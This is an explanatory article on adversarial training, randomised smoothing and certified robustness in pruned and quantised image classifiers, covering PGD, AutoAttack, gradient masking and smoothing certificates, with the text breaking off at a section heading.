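# Adversarial training, randomised smoothing and verifiable training in compressed neural networks

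## What do robustness, certification and compression mean for a neural network?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units (neurons) joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical weight that training adjusts using labelled examples. These networks are accurate on ordinary pictures, but very small changes to the pixels, computed to mislead the network, can often make it give a wrong answer. The networks also tend to be large, which makes them hard to run on a phone, camera or sensor.

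Robust training addresses the first problem, and compression addresses the second. Researchers mostly worked on the two separately until around 2019. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) removed up to 99% of the weights from networks trained in four ways: iterative adversarial training (training on attacked images), randomised smoothing (voting over noisy copies of the input), and CROWN-IBP and MixTrain (which both train on provable bounds).

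### Attacks, budgets and datasets

A classifier with weights $\theta$ takes a list of pixel values $x$ and returns one score per class. It predicts the class with the highest score. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the scores fit the correct label $y$.

An adversarial example is an input $x + \delta$ that is very close to a correctly classified input $x$ but gets the wrong class. "Very close" is usually defined by a perturbation budget, which consists of a norm that measures the size of the change $\delta$ and a limit on that size. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of $\delta$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

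Image files store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker move every value by up to 8 steps in either direction, or about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so moving all of them by 8 steps makes a change of l2 length $8/255 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. An l2 budget limits the change to the image as a whole, so an attacker with a budget of 0.5 could move every value by about 2 steps or a single value by 127. "Robust" means little without a stated norm and size, and even then it covers only that kind of change. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that rotating or shifting a picture is unlikely to fall within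 the standard budgets.

Most of the experiments use one of three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, including 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). SVHN has images of the same size showing digits from house numbers in Google Street View, with 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing (JuliaHub, *The Street View House Numbers (SVHN) Dataset*). ImageNet has more than 14 million labelled photographs, but researchers usually use a subset that covers 1,000 categories.

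### The min-max problem

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on unmodified images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[W(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad \text{where}\quad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution that images and labels come from, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the budget. The inner part, $W$, is the largest loss that any allowed change to an image can cause. The outer part minimises the average of these losses over the network's weights. If the inner maximum is small enough for an image, no attack within the budget can make the network misclassify it.

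The inner maximum is very hard to compute. Networks in this literature mostly use ReLU neurons, which pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we knew which neurons were on, the network would reduce to a linear function, and its worst case would be easy to find. But a change within the budget can switch neurons on or off, and $n$ neurons that could be either leave up to $2^n$ patterns to consider, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 neurons. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early exact verifier for ReLU networks, proves that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Verifiers have improved a lot since then, but De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still describes their worst-case running time as exponential in network size. Training would need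 an exact answer for every image at every pass, which is infeasible for networks of a useful size.

So researchers approximate the maximum, either from below or from above. An attack finds some allowed point $x_{\mathrm{adv}}$ with a high loss, and the true maximum is at least as high as the loss there. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps uphill on the loss and returns to the allowed region after each step. Bound propagation works from the other side: it computes limits that the network's scores cannot exceed for any input in the allowed region, and the loss at those limits is at least as high as the true maximum. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, present the two as under- and over-approximations of the same quantity:

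$$L_{\text{attack}} \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L_{\text{bound}}$$

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, so the true maximum can still be well above it. Certified training minimises the right-hand side, which forces the true maximum down but also penalises the network for any slack in the bound. Kaulen and colleagues report that the resulting networks generally perform far worse on clean data than conventionally trained ones. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a different classifier, the majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input, so it doesn't need to bound the original network.

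### Three accuracies and their order

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a particular attack modifies them. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved that no change within the budget alters the answer. *HYDRA* calls the first and third benign accuracy and verified robust accuracy. People care most about true robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every change within the budget, but they usually cannot measure it directly.

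Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, which cannot exceed empirical robust accuracy. For example, let an image's margin be the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so that a positive margin means a correct answer. If the lowest margin anywhere within the perturbation budget is 0.4, the network is robust on this image. An attack that gets the margin down to 0.9 fails to fool it. A verifier with loose bounds might show only that the margin stays above −0.3, which does not prove robustness. The image then counts towards empirical and true robust accuracy, but not certified accuracy.

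In general, a sound proof for an image implies that the network is truly robust there, and true robustness implies that every attack within the budget fails. Neither implication runs in reverse. Averaging over the test set gives

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{empirical robust accuracy}$$

True robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving the image alone is one of the allowed changes.

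A stronger attack gives a tighter upper limit on robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for a budget of 8/255 that reached 87.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. The network was the same each time, but the stronger attacks caused it to misclassify more images. These results show only that its true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 45.8%.

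This ordering holds only when the accuracies are for the same network, budget and test images. Sehwag and colleagues report 51.9% empirical robust accuracy for an adversarially trained VGG-16 (a standard convolutional network) on CIFAR-10, and 61.1% certified accuracy for a VGG-16 trained with randomised smoothing. The higher certified figure doesn't contradict the ordering, because it is for a budget of 2/255 rather than 8/255 and for a network with different weights. Certificates from randomised smoothing are also probabilistic, so the certified accuracy is a lower limit only with high probability.

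A certificate on its own establishes only that the answer stays the same throughout a region, and that answer may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certified everywhere but useless. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct answers, so measuring it requires labels. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, so a classifier that always returns the same class scores 10% on all three measures. A robust accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10 usually means that training has collapsed.

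Clean accuracy should be reported alongside robust accuracy because robustness tends to lower it. In the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, the architecture that reached 87.3% clean accuracy with adversarial training reaches 95.2% with ordinary training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes an informal theorem about how this can happen. In some data, many features each weakly indicate the correct class, and a classifier that averages them is very accurate. An attacker can shift all of these features in the wrong direction at once, so a robust classifier has to ignore them and therefore makes more errors on clean images.

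### Making a network smaller

Running a network on the device itself avoids the delay of contacting a server, keeps the data private and works without a connection, but memory is limited. Machine-learning systems on microcontrollers often have a memory footprint of between 64 and 256 kB (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025, *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers*). A network with ten million weights at the usual 32 bits (4 bytes) per weight takes 40 MB.

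Pruning removes weights by multiplying each of the network's $N$ weights by the matching entry of a mask $m$ of zeros and ones. If the mask keeps $k$ weights, the pruning ratio is $1 - k/N$. There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the traditional shortcut is magnitude pruning, which deletes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights and leaves each layer the same shape, with zeros where the deleted weights were. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons or filters (a filter is a small grid of weights that a convolutional layer slides across the image), so the layers shrink.

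Unstructured pruning typically reaches much higher ratios than structured pruning, but it speeds up a network only if the software or hardware can skip the scattered zeros. *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that structured pruning of small language models could make the stored file 21–49% bigger, because the new layer sizes no longer fitted the blocks that the storage format uses.

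Quantisation keeps all the weights and stores each with fewer bits. The standard recipe divides a value $r$ by a scale $S$, rounds to the nearest integer, adds an offset $Z$ and clips the result to the available range:

$$q = \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(r/S) + Z,\; q_{\min},\; q_{\max}\big)$$

With a scale of 0.01 and no offset, a weight of 0.1234 becomes the integer 12, which the network treats as 0.12. Going from 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers cuts memory by a factor of four, and Abushahla and colleagues put the energy saving for the basic multiply-and-add operation at about twentyfold. Engineers can round the weights after training (post-training quantisation) or simulate the rounding during training so that the network adapts to it (quantisation-aware training). Combining quantisation with pruning saves even more memory. Removing 99% of ten million weights leaves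 100,000, which take up 100 kB at 8 bits each, plus some space to record their positions.

Distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". In the standard form that De Palma gives, the student $f$ minimises

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda T^2\, \mathrm{KL}_T\big(f(x), t(x)\big)$$

where the second term measures the gap between the student's class probabilities and those of the teacher $t$. The temperature $T$ softens both sets of probabilities, so that the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher finds plausible, and $\lambda$ sets how much the imitation counts. This loss contains no attacker, and its inventors designed it to transfer ordinary accuracy. Transferring robustness takes a modified version.

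Researchers usually pre-train a full-size network, prune it, then fine-tune the remaining weights to recover lost accuracy. Some repeat the last two steps, removing a little more each time. *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks* (Sehwag, Wang et al., 2019) used 40 rounds of pruning, each followed by 5 passes over the training data, whereas *HYDRA* (2020), from largely the same team, prunes once. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor et al., 2024), which catalogues 26 methods for pruning robust networks, cites comparisons that found a negligible difference between pruning once and pruning repeatedly.

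Pre-training and fine-tuning each minimise a loss, and the weights to remove can also be chosen by minimising one. Each of these steps can use the ordinary loss, the attack loss or the bound loss. Compression changes the function the network computes, so robustness figures and certificates from before compression do not automatically apply to the smaller network.

### Why the two goals might conflict

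Robust accuracy could fall sooner than clean accuracy as the pruning ratio rises, because pruning removes capacity and robustness seems to require more of it. A fairly simple boundary may be enough to separate two sets of points, but robustness under an l-infinity budget requires the boundary to separate boxes drawn around those points. Mądry and colleagues argue that this takes a more complicated boundary and hence a network with more capacity. In their experiments, small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every input, even though ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers. This evidence is only suggestive for pruning, since a pruned network inherits weights from a large trained one, while the small networks were trained from scratch.

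Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, propose a second mechanism. A layer is easy to compress when a few rows or directions of its weight matrix dominate the rest, but the layer also amplifies its input most in those directions. For example, suppose a matrix has 100 directions of equal strength 0.1. If all of that strength moves into one direction while the matrix's overall size (the root of the summed squares) stays fixed, that direction has strength 1, and a perturbation aligned with it comes out ten times larger than before. They found that the resulting weakness persisted under adversarial training. Their theory concerns structured compressibility, so it applies less directly to the unstructured pruning in *HYDRA*.

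The earlier evidence they review is mixed, and includes a result in which moderate sparsity improved robustness and only excessive sparsity harmed it. A pruned network may also be easier to verify, even if it is less robust, because the worst-case computation needed for exact verification grows steeply with network size.

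## How does iterative adversarial training work, and what does it leave unproved?

Iterative adversarial training attacks each training image with PGD and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked version. Because the weights keep changing, an old attack may no longer work, so the procedure computes a new one every time an image comes up.

### One training step

The attack first adds a random change within the budget to the image $x$, which gives a starting point $x^0$. It then repeats the update

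$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The attack uses only the sign of each rate and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. This is the best small step under an l-infinity budget, because the budget limits each value separately, so moving one value less does not allow the others to move more. If a step takes a value outside its allowed range, the projection $\Pi$ sets it to the nearest end of that range.

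For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Sehwag and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and 10 steps of 2/255. Take the earlier example of a red value of 120, which has to stay between 112 and 128, and suppose the random start puts it at 123. Its first six steps might go as follows:

| Step | Sign of the gradient | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | + | 129 | 128 |
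| 4 | + | 130 | 128 |
| 5 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 6 | − | 124 | 124 |

The sign can flip at step 5 because the other 3,071 values in the image have also moved, and this value's effect depends on them. If the sign stays negative, the value finishes at 116. Ten steps of 2 add up to 20, which is more than the range's width of 16, so a value can reach either end from any starting point.

After the last attack step, training computes the loss on the attacked image and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, treating the image as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for a ReLU network under PGD, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. With 10 attack steps, each image takes about 11 forward and backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training.

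### Why researchers trusted PGD

Earlier work mostly trained on the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of the full budget size. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network could overfit to the narrow set of changes FGSM produces and have no robustness to PGD. They trained on PGD instead, but this left open how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss.

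Their main evidence came from running PGD on individual images from CIFAR-10 and MNIST (a dataset of handwritten digits), starting from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended at many different local maxima, in directions almost perpendicular to one another, but the final losses were very similar and had no outliers. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find maxima with much higher loss, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss could still exist.

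Their other main finding was that the loss training could reach on attacked images fell as network capacity grew. They tested this by repeatedly doubling the width of a small MNIST network and by widening a CIFAR-10 network tenfold. They expected even larger networks to improve robustness further.

This suggested that compression would reduce robustness. The VGG-16 in *HYDRA* has 15.3 million weights. Removing 99% of them leaves about 153,000, fewer than the smallest unpruned network in that study has (210,000). If robustness depends on the number of weights in the finished network, pruning on this scale should destroy most of it. But a pruned network gets its weights from a large one, so pruning can still preserve robustness if a network needs the extra weights mainly to find a robust classifier during training, not to represent one.

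### Adding unlabelled images

*HYDRA* used robust self-training instead of the 2017 recipe for its main CIFAR-10 results. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) introduced this method in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They started from a theoretical result that, in a simple model with two Gaussian classes, robust classification needs more examples than ordinary classification, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. They proved that the extra examples do not need labels in this model.

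Carmon and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, then used it to assign labels ("pseudo-labels") to 500,000 new images, and finally trained a second network robustly on both sets. The new images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in that collection don't belong to any of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they trained a separate classifier with an eleventh class for "none of these" and took the 50,000 best-scoring images for each of the ten real classes. They excluded any image close to a CIFAR-10 test image.

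For the robust stage they used a loss called TRADES:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image. The second measures the largest shift an attack can cause in the network's class probabilities $p_\theta$, and PGD approximates this maximum. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and stability. The second term doesn't contain the label $y$, which helps explain why images with imperfect labels are still useful.

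At a budget of 8/255, the resulting network kept 62.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, against 55.4% for TRADES without the new images and 45.8% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7%. Using 100,000 new images gave about half the gain. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy, so the images improve robustness only when training also includes attacks. SVHN's 531,000 extra images have true labels, which allowed a direct check on the pseudo-labels. At a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with pseudo-labels and 86.4% with the true labels.

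This matters when reading *HYDRA*, where the unpruned VGG-16 starts at 51.9% robust accuracy. For a separate comparison, Sehwag and colleagues used a VGG-16 trained by the 2017 method, which reaches 44.2%. The two networks may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that comparing pruned networks across papers can mislead if we don't check how each team trained them.

### Why surviving an attack is not a proof

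If PGD fails to find an adversarial example for an image, we know only that the points it visited are classified correctly. Random restarts check more points, but they can easily miss rare failures. If one random start in a million leads to a misclassification, 100,000 restarts have about a 90% chance of missing it, and their final losses will look tightly concentrated.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *MixTrain*, built an attack that looks for better starting points for PGD. An ordinary gradient describes the loss at a single point, whereas their interval attack uses bound propagation to find two parallel linear functions that enclose the network's output over a small region. Their shared slope is the "interval gradient". For example, if the bounds for an input $x$ between 0 and 1 are $2x$ and $2x+3$, the interval gradient is 2. The attack enlarges the region until the bounds no longer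 rule out a wrong answer or the region reaches about half the budget, takes a step along the interval gradient, and repeats. It then runs ordinary PGD from the resulting point.

They tested it on two fully connected MNIST networks that they had trained with PGD at a budget of 0.3. Both attacks had the same running time:

| Network | PGD success | Interval attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 512 neurons | 39.2% | 56.2% |
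| 5 hidden layers of 2,048 neurons | 34.4% | 44.4% |

On the smaller network, 20 iterations of the interval attack took about as long as 7,200 iterations of PGD. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 random starts. PGD's losses were again small and concentrated, while the interval attack found many points with much larger losses. PGD's losses can therefore be concentrated without being close to the true maximum.

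I would not read the size of the gap as typical, because these networks were fairly weak to begin with. PGD succeeded on more than a third of the images, whereas the convolutional MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 89.3% accuracy against their strongest PGD attack. The gap also doesn't show that training should use the interval attack. When Wang and colleagues used it to train a small MNIST network, the training had not converged as well as PGD training after 12 hours.

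### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

An attack can also fail because the network has no useful gradient for it to follow, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist near the input, but PGD cannot find them.

Very large scores are enough to cause this. Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 200. The network then gives the other class a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss becomes zero, so PGD stays where it started. Dividing both scores by 100 changes none of the network's answers, but it raises the other class's probability to about 12% and makes the gradient usable again.

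*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, none of which came with a proof of robustness. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The attacks were adaptive, meaning that each was designed with the particular defence in mind. Some defences clean the image with an operation that has no usable derivative. Against these, the attack runs the operation as normal but computes the gradient as if the operation had left the image unchanged. Against defences that add randomness, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

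They also listed warning signs. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and an attack without access to the network's gradients should not beat one with access. An attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed, because it can replace the whole picture. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, found a case that failed this last test. An iterative attack left one small network with 16% accuracy even when it could set every pixel to any value. The researchers had to refine their attack before they could measure robustness.

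PGD training was one of the nine defences and held up under attack, with 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255). This is good but limited evidence for the method. As Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack is enough to break a defence.

### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill, and the people testing a defence are often its inventors. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore assembled a fixed test, AutoAttack, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. They traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and halves them when progress stalls, each time restarting from the best point so far. They also introduced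 a loss that rescaling the scores cannot affect:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss doesn't change.

AutoAttack runs four attacks. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and one with a form of the new loss that targets particular wrong classes. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The variety matters because one CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% with the new loss.

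Croce and Hein retested 49 published models that had no random components. Accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13. Most adversarially trained networks lost much less. The network of Carmon and colleagues fell from 62.5% to 59.5%, and that of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.6% to 88.5% on MNIST. The conjecture by Mądry and colleagues about gradient attacks was too strong as a general claim, but on their own networks PGD was nearly as effective as the best attacks available three years later.

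*HYDRA* reports mainly PGD results, with 50 steps and 10 restarts, so its headline figures are somewhat high. Raising the number of restarts to 100 lowered the unpruned VGG-16's robust accuracy by only another 0.7 points, but AutoAttack lowered it from 51.9% to 48.3%, and from 48.7% to 44.8% for the network with 95% of its weights removed. The similar drops suggest that pruning did not create false robustness through gradient masking, at least in this case.

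Adversarial training can still produce masking by accident. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 (similar to CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes) with identical settings but different random seeds. One network had 24.4% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. Square Attack alone reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, and a gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one is a warning sign of masking. At these settings 7 of 10 runs showed the problem, but none did with larger batches or a higher $\beta$. *HYDRA*'s CIFAR-10 training builds on the TRADES-based method of Carmon and colleagues, so its AutoAttack check is more important than it may have seemed in 2020.

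### Adversarial training since 2025

The inner loop has hardly changed. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still uses 10 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, along with the TRADES loss. The biggest change has been in the training data. Long adversarial training tends to cause robust overfitting, in which robustness on test images worsens while the training loss keeps improving. The most effective remedy so far is to train on images from diffusion models (image generators that learn to remove noise), and Huang and colleagues use between 1 million and 50 million such images for CIFAR-10. They also train the classifier's internal representation of each attacked image to resemble the diffusion model's, which improved both clean and robust accuracy across the datasets they tried.

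More data and larger networks may not raise robust accuracy to 100%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a scaling trend for CIFAR-10 that levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people, so their original labels are arguably no longer correct.

Other researchers have returned to one-step training to save computation. Its main problem is catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy against PGD dropping to 0% within a few epochs while accuracy against FGSM rises rapidly, so one-step results need testing with a stronger attack. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) attributes the collapse to the limited directions a single step can take, which the network learns to recognise like a backdoor trigger.

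One-step adversarial training now comes fairly close to PGD training on standard tests. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) adds a safeguard to a one-step method that collapses in about half of its runs. All four runs with the safeguard avoided collapse, and they averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network. Only a multi-step PGD method did better in the paper's comparison, and it needed several times as much computation. PGD training also remains a standard baseline. *MLS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can improve machine-learning methods, includes the task of writing a better adversarial training procedure and compares the results with PGD training, TRADES and two later variants.

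AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness, though Croce and Hein proposed it only as a minimum test. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls it the de facto standard but cites evidence that such attacks overestimate the robustness of some defences, including ensembles of networks. RobustBench, the main public ranking, uses AutoAttack and excludes defences that rely on randomness when classifying an image, because adaptive attacks frequently break them.

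Training on l-infinity attacks also gives limited protection against other kinds of change to the input, as Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models tested against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy across the attacks was below random guessing.

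## How does randomised smoothing turn noise into a guarantee?

Randomised smoothing guarantees that no l2 change up to a certain size can alter the classifier's answer, because that answer is a vote over noisy copies of the image. A small change to the image barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it can barely alter the vote.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let $f$ be the base network, treated as a function that returns a single class. The smoothed classifier $g$ is

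$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ adds an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. *HYDRA* uses $\sigma = 0.25$, which typically shifts a value by about 64 on the 0–255 scale.

Suppose the base network assigns noisy copies of $x$ to their most common class with probability $p_A$, and to the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every change to $x$ with an l2 length below

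$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.977) \approx 2$. Since $p_B$ is at most $1 - p_A$, the radius is always at least

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.977$, this gives a certified radius of about 0.5. Most papers use the simpler formula because it requires only one estimated probability. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that this formula certifies nothing when $p_A$ is one half or less, but the full formula still can certify a radius. If the top class gets 45% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, the full formula gives a radius of about 0.09 at $\sigma = 0.25$.

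The theorem makes no assumptions about $f$. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this the "black-box" property. The certificate depends only on the network's class probabilities under noise, which is why smoothing could certify ImageNet networks in 2019, when no other certified defence could. The black-box property also makes smoothing easy to combine with compression, since a pruned network is another base classifier whose votes we can sample.

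### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof covers the worst case among all base networks that return class A on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. A fixed change $\delta$ to the input moves the centre of the noisy copies from $x$ to $x + \delta$. With two classes, the worst network returns the wrong class in a region that has a total probability of at most $1 - p_A$ under the original noise and is as probable as possible under the shifted noise.

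The best points to include are those where the shifted density is largest relative to the original density. For Gaussian noise, this ratio grows steadily in the direction of $\delta$ and doesn't change in any direction perpendicular to it. So the adversary takes everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and the worst base network is a linear classifier that splits the input space into two halves. For this network, the probability of class A after the change is

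$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

The probability of class A stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2$ is less than the certified radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.958$, a change of length 0.25 can lower that probability to 77% at worst, and lowering it to 50% takes a change of length at least 0.43.

Two earlier proofs had given smaller radii for the same procedure. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest that can be proved without knowing more about the network, because the linear classifier above is a counterexample to any larger one. A real network is not linear, so the true radius of its smoothed version may be larger than the certified one.

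### Certification by sampling

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so certification estimates it from random samples. Cohen and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Run the base network on a small number of noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Run it on a much larger number of fresh noisy copies, count the votes for the candidate, and compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.
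3. If the lower bound is above one half, return the candidate and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}$ of the bound. Otherwise abstain.

The second batch has to be fresh because the top class in the first batch may have won by luck, and counting the same votes again would overstate $p_A$.

Sehwag and colleagues used 100 copies for the first step and 10,000 for the second, with $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. They counted an image as robust if its certified radius reached 110/255, or about 0.43, which serves as a stand-in for an l-infinity budget of 2/255. With these settings, the possible outcomes for an image include:

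| Votes for the candidate (of 10,000) | Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 0.80 |
| 9,900 | 0.987 | 0.55 |
| 9,640 | 0.958 | 0.43 |
| 9,000 | 0.890 | 0.31 |
| 5,100 | 0.495 | abstain |

In the first row, the bound is the value of $p_A$ at which all 10,000 votes would agree with probability 0.001, which is $0.001^{1/10000} \approx 0.9993$. No image can have a higher bound, so 0.80 is the largest radius that these settings can certify, even for a classifier that never changes its answer. Ten times as many samples would raise the maximum only to 0.95. This limit is why plots of certified accuracy against radius fall gradually and then drop suddenly to zero.

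An image passes *HYDRA*'s test when at least about 96.4% of its noisy copies get the correct label. An image with 95% agreement fails, even though its smoothed prediction is correct and robust within a slightly smaller radius. Pruning can therefore lower certified accuracy by making the network slightly less consistent under noise, even if no majority vote changes.

Randomised smoothing runs the network thousands of times for each image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of runs by replacing most of the sampling with calculation.

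### What the certificate covers

The guarantee is probabilistic. With $\alpha = 0.001$, each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so we should expect no more than 10 false certificates among 10,000 test images. This chance of error comes from the sampling, not the attacker, and we can make it as small as we like by taking more samples or using a smaller $\alpha$. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was not very sensitive to $\alpha$.

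The certified region is a ball in l2 distance because Gaussian noise is the same in every direction. The guarantee covers l-infinity changes up to a given size only if the cube containing those changes fits inside the ball.

The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base network. The base network may have adversarial examples very close to $x$, since a wrong answer at a few nearby points hardly affects the vote. If a device saves time by running the base network once on the original image, its prediction is not certified.

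In use, the device also has to estimate the vote, usually with fewer samples than certification needs. Cohen and colleagues let it abstain when the top two classes are too close to separate. On ImageNet with $\sigma = 0.25$, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and on 1% with 10,000. They note that an attacker can exploit abstention with a change slightly shorter than the true robust radius, which can push the vote close to an even split and make the device abstain much of the time. The certificate doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees only that the change won't alter the majority class.

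### Training the base network

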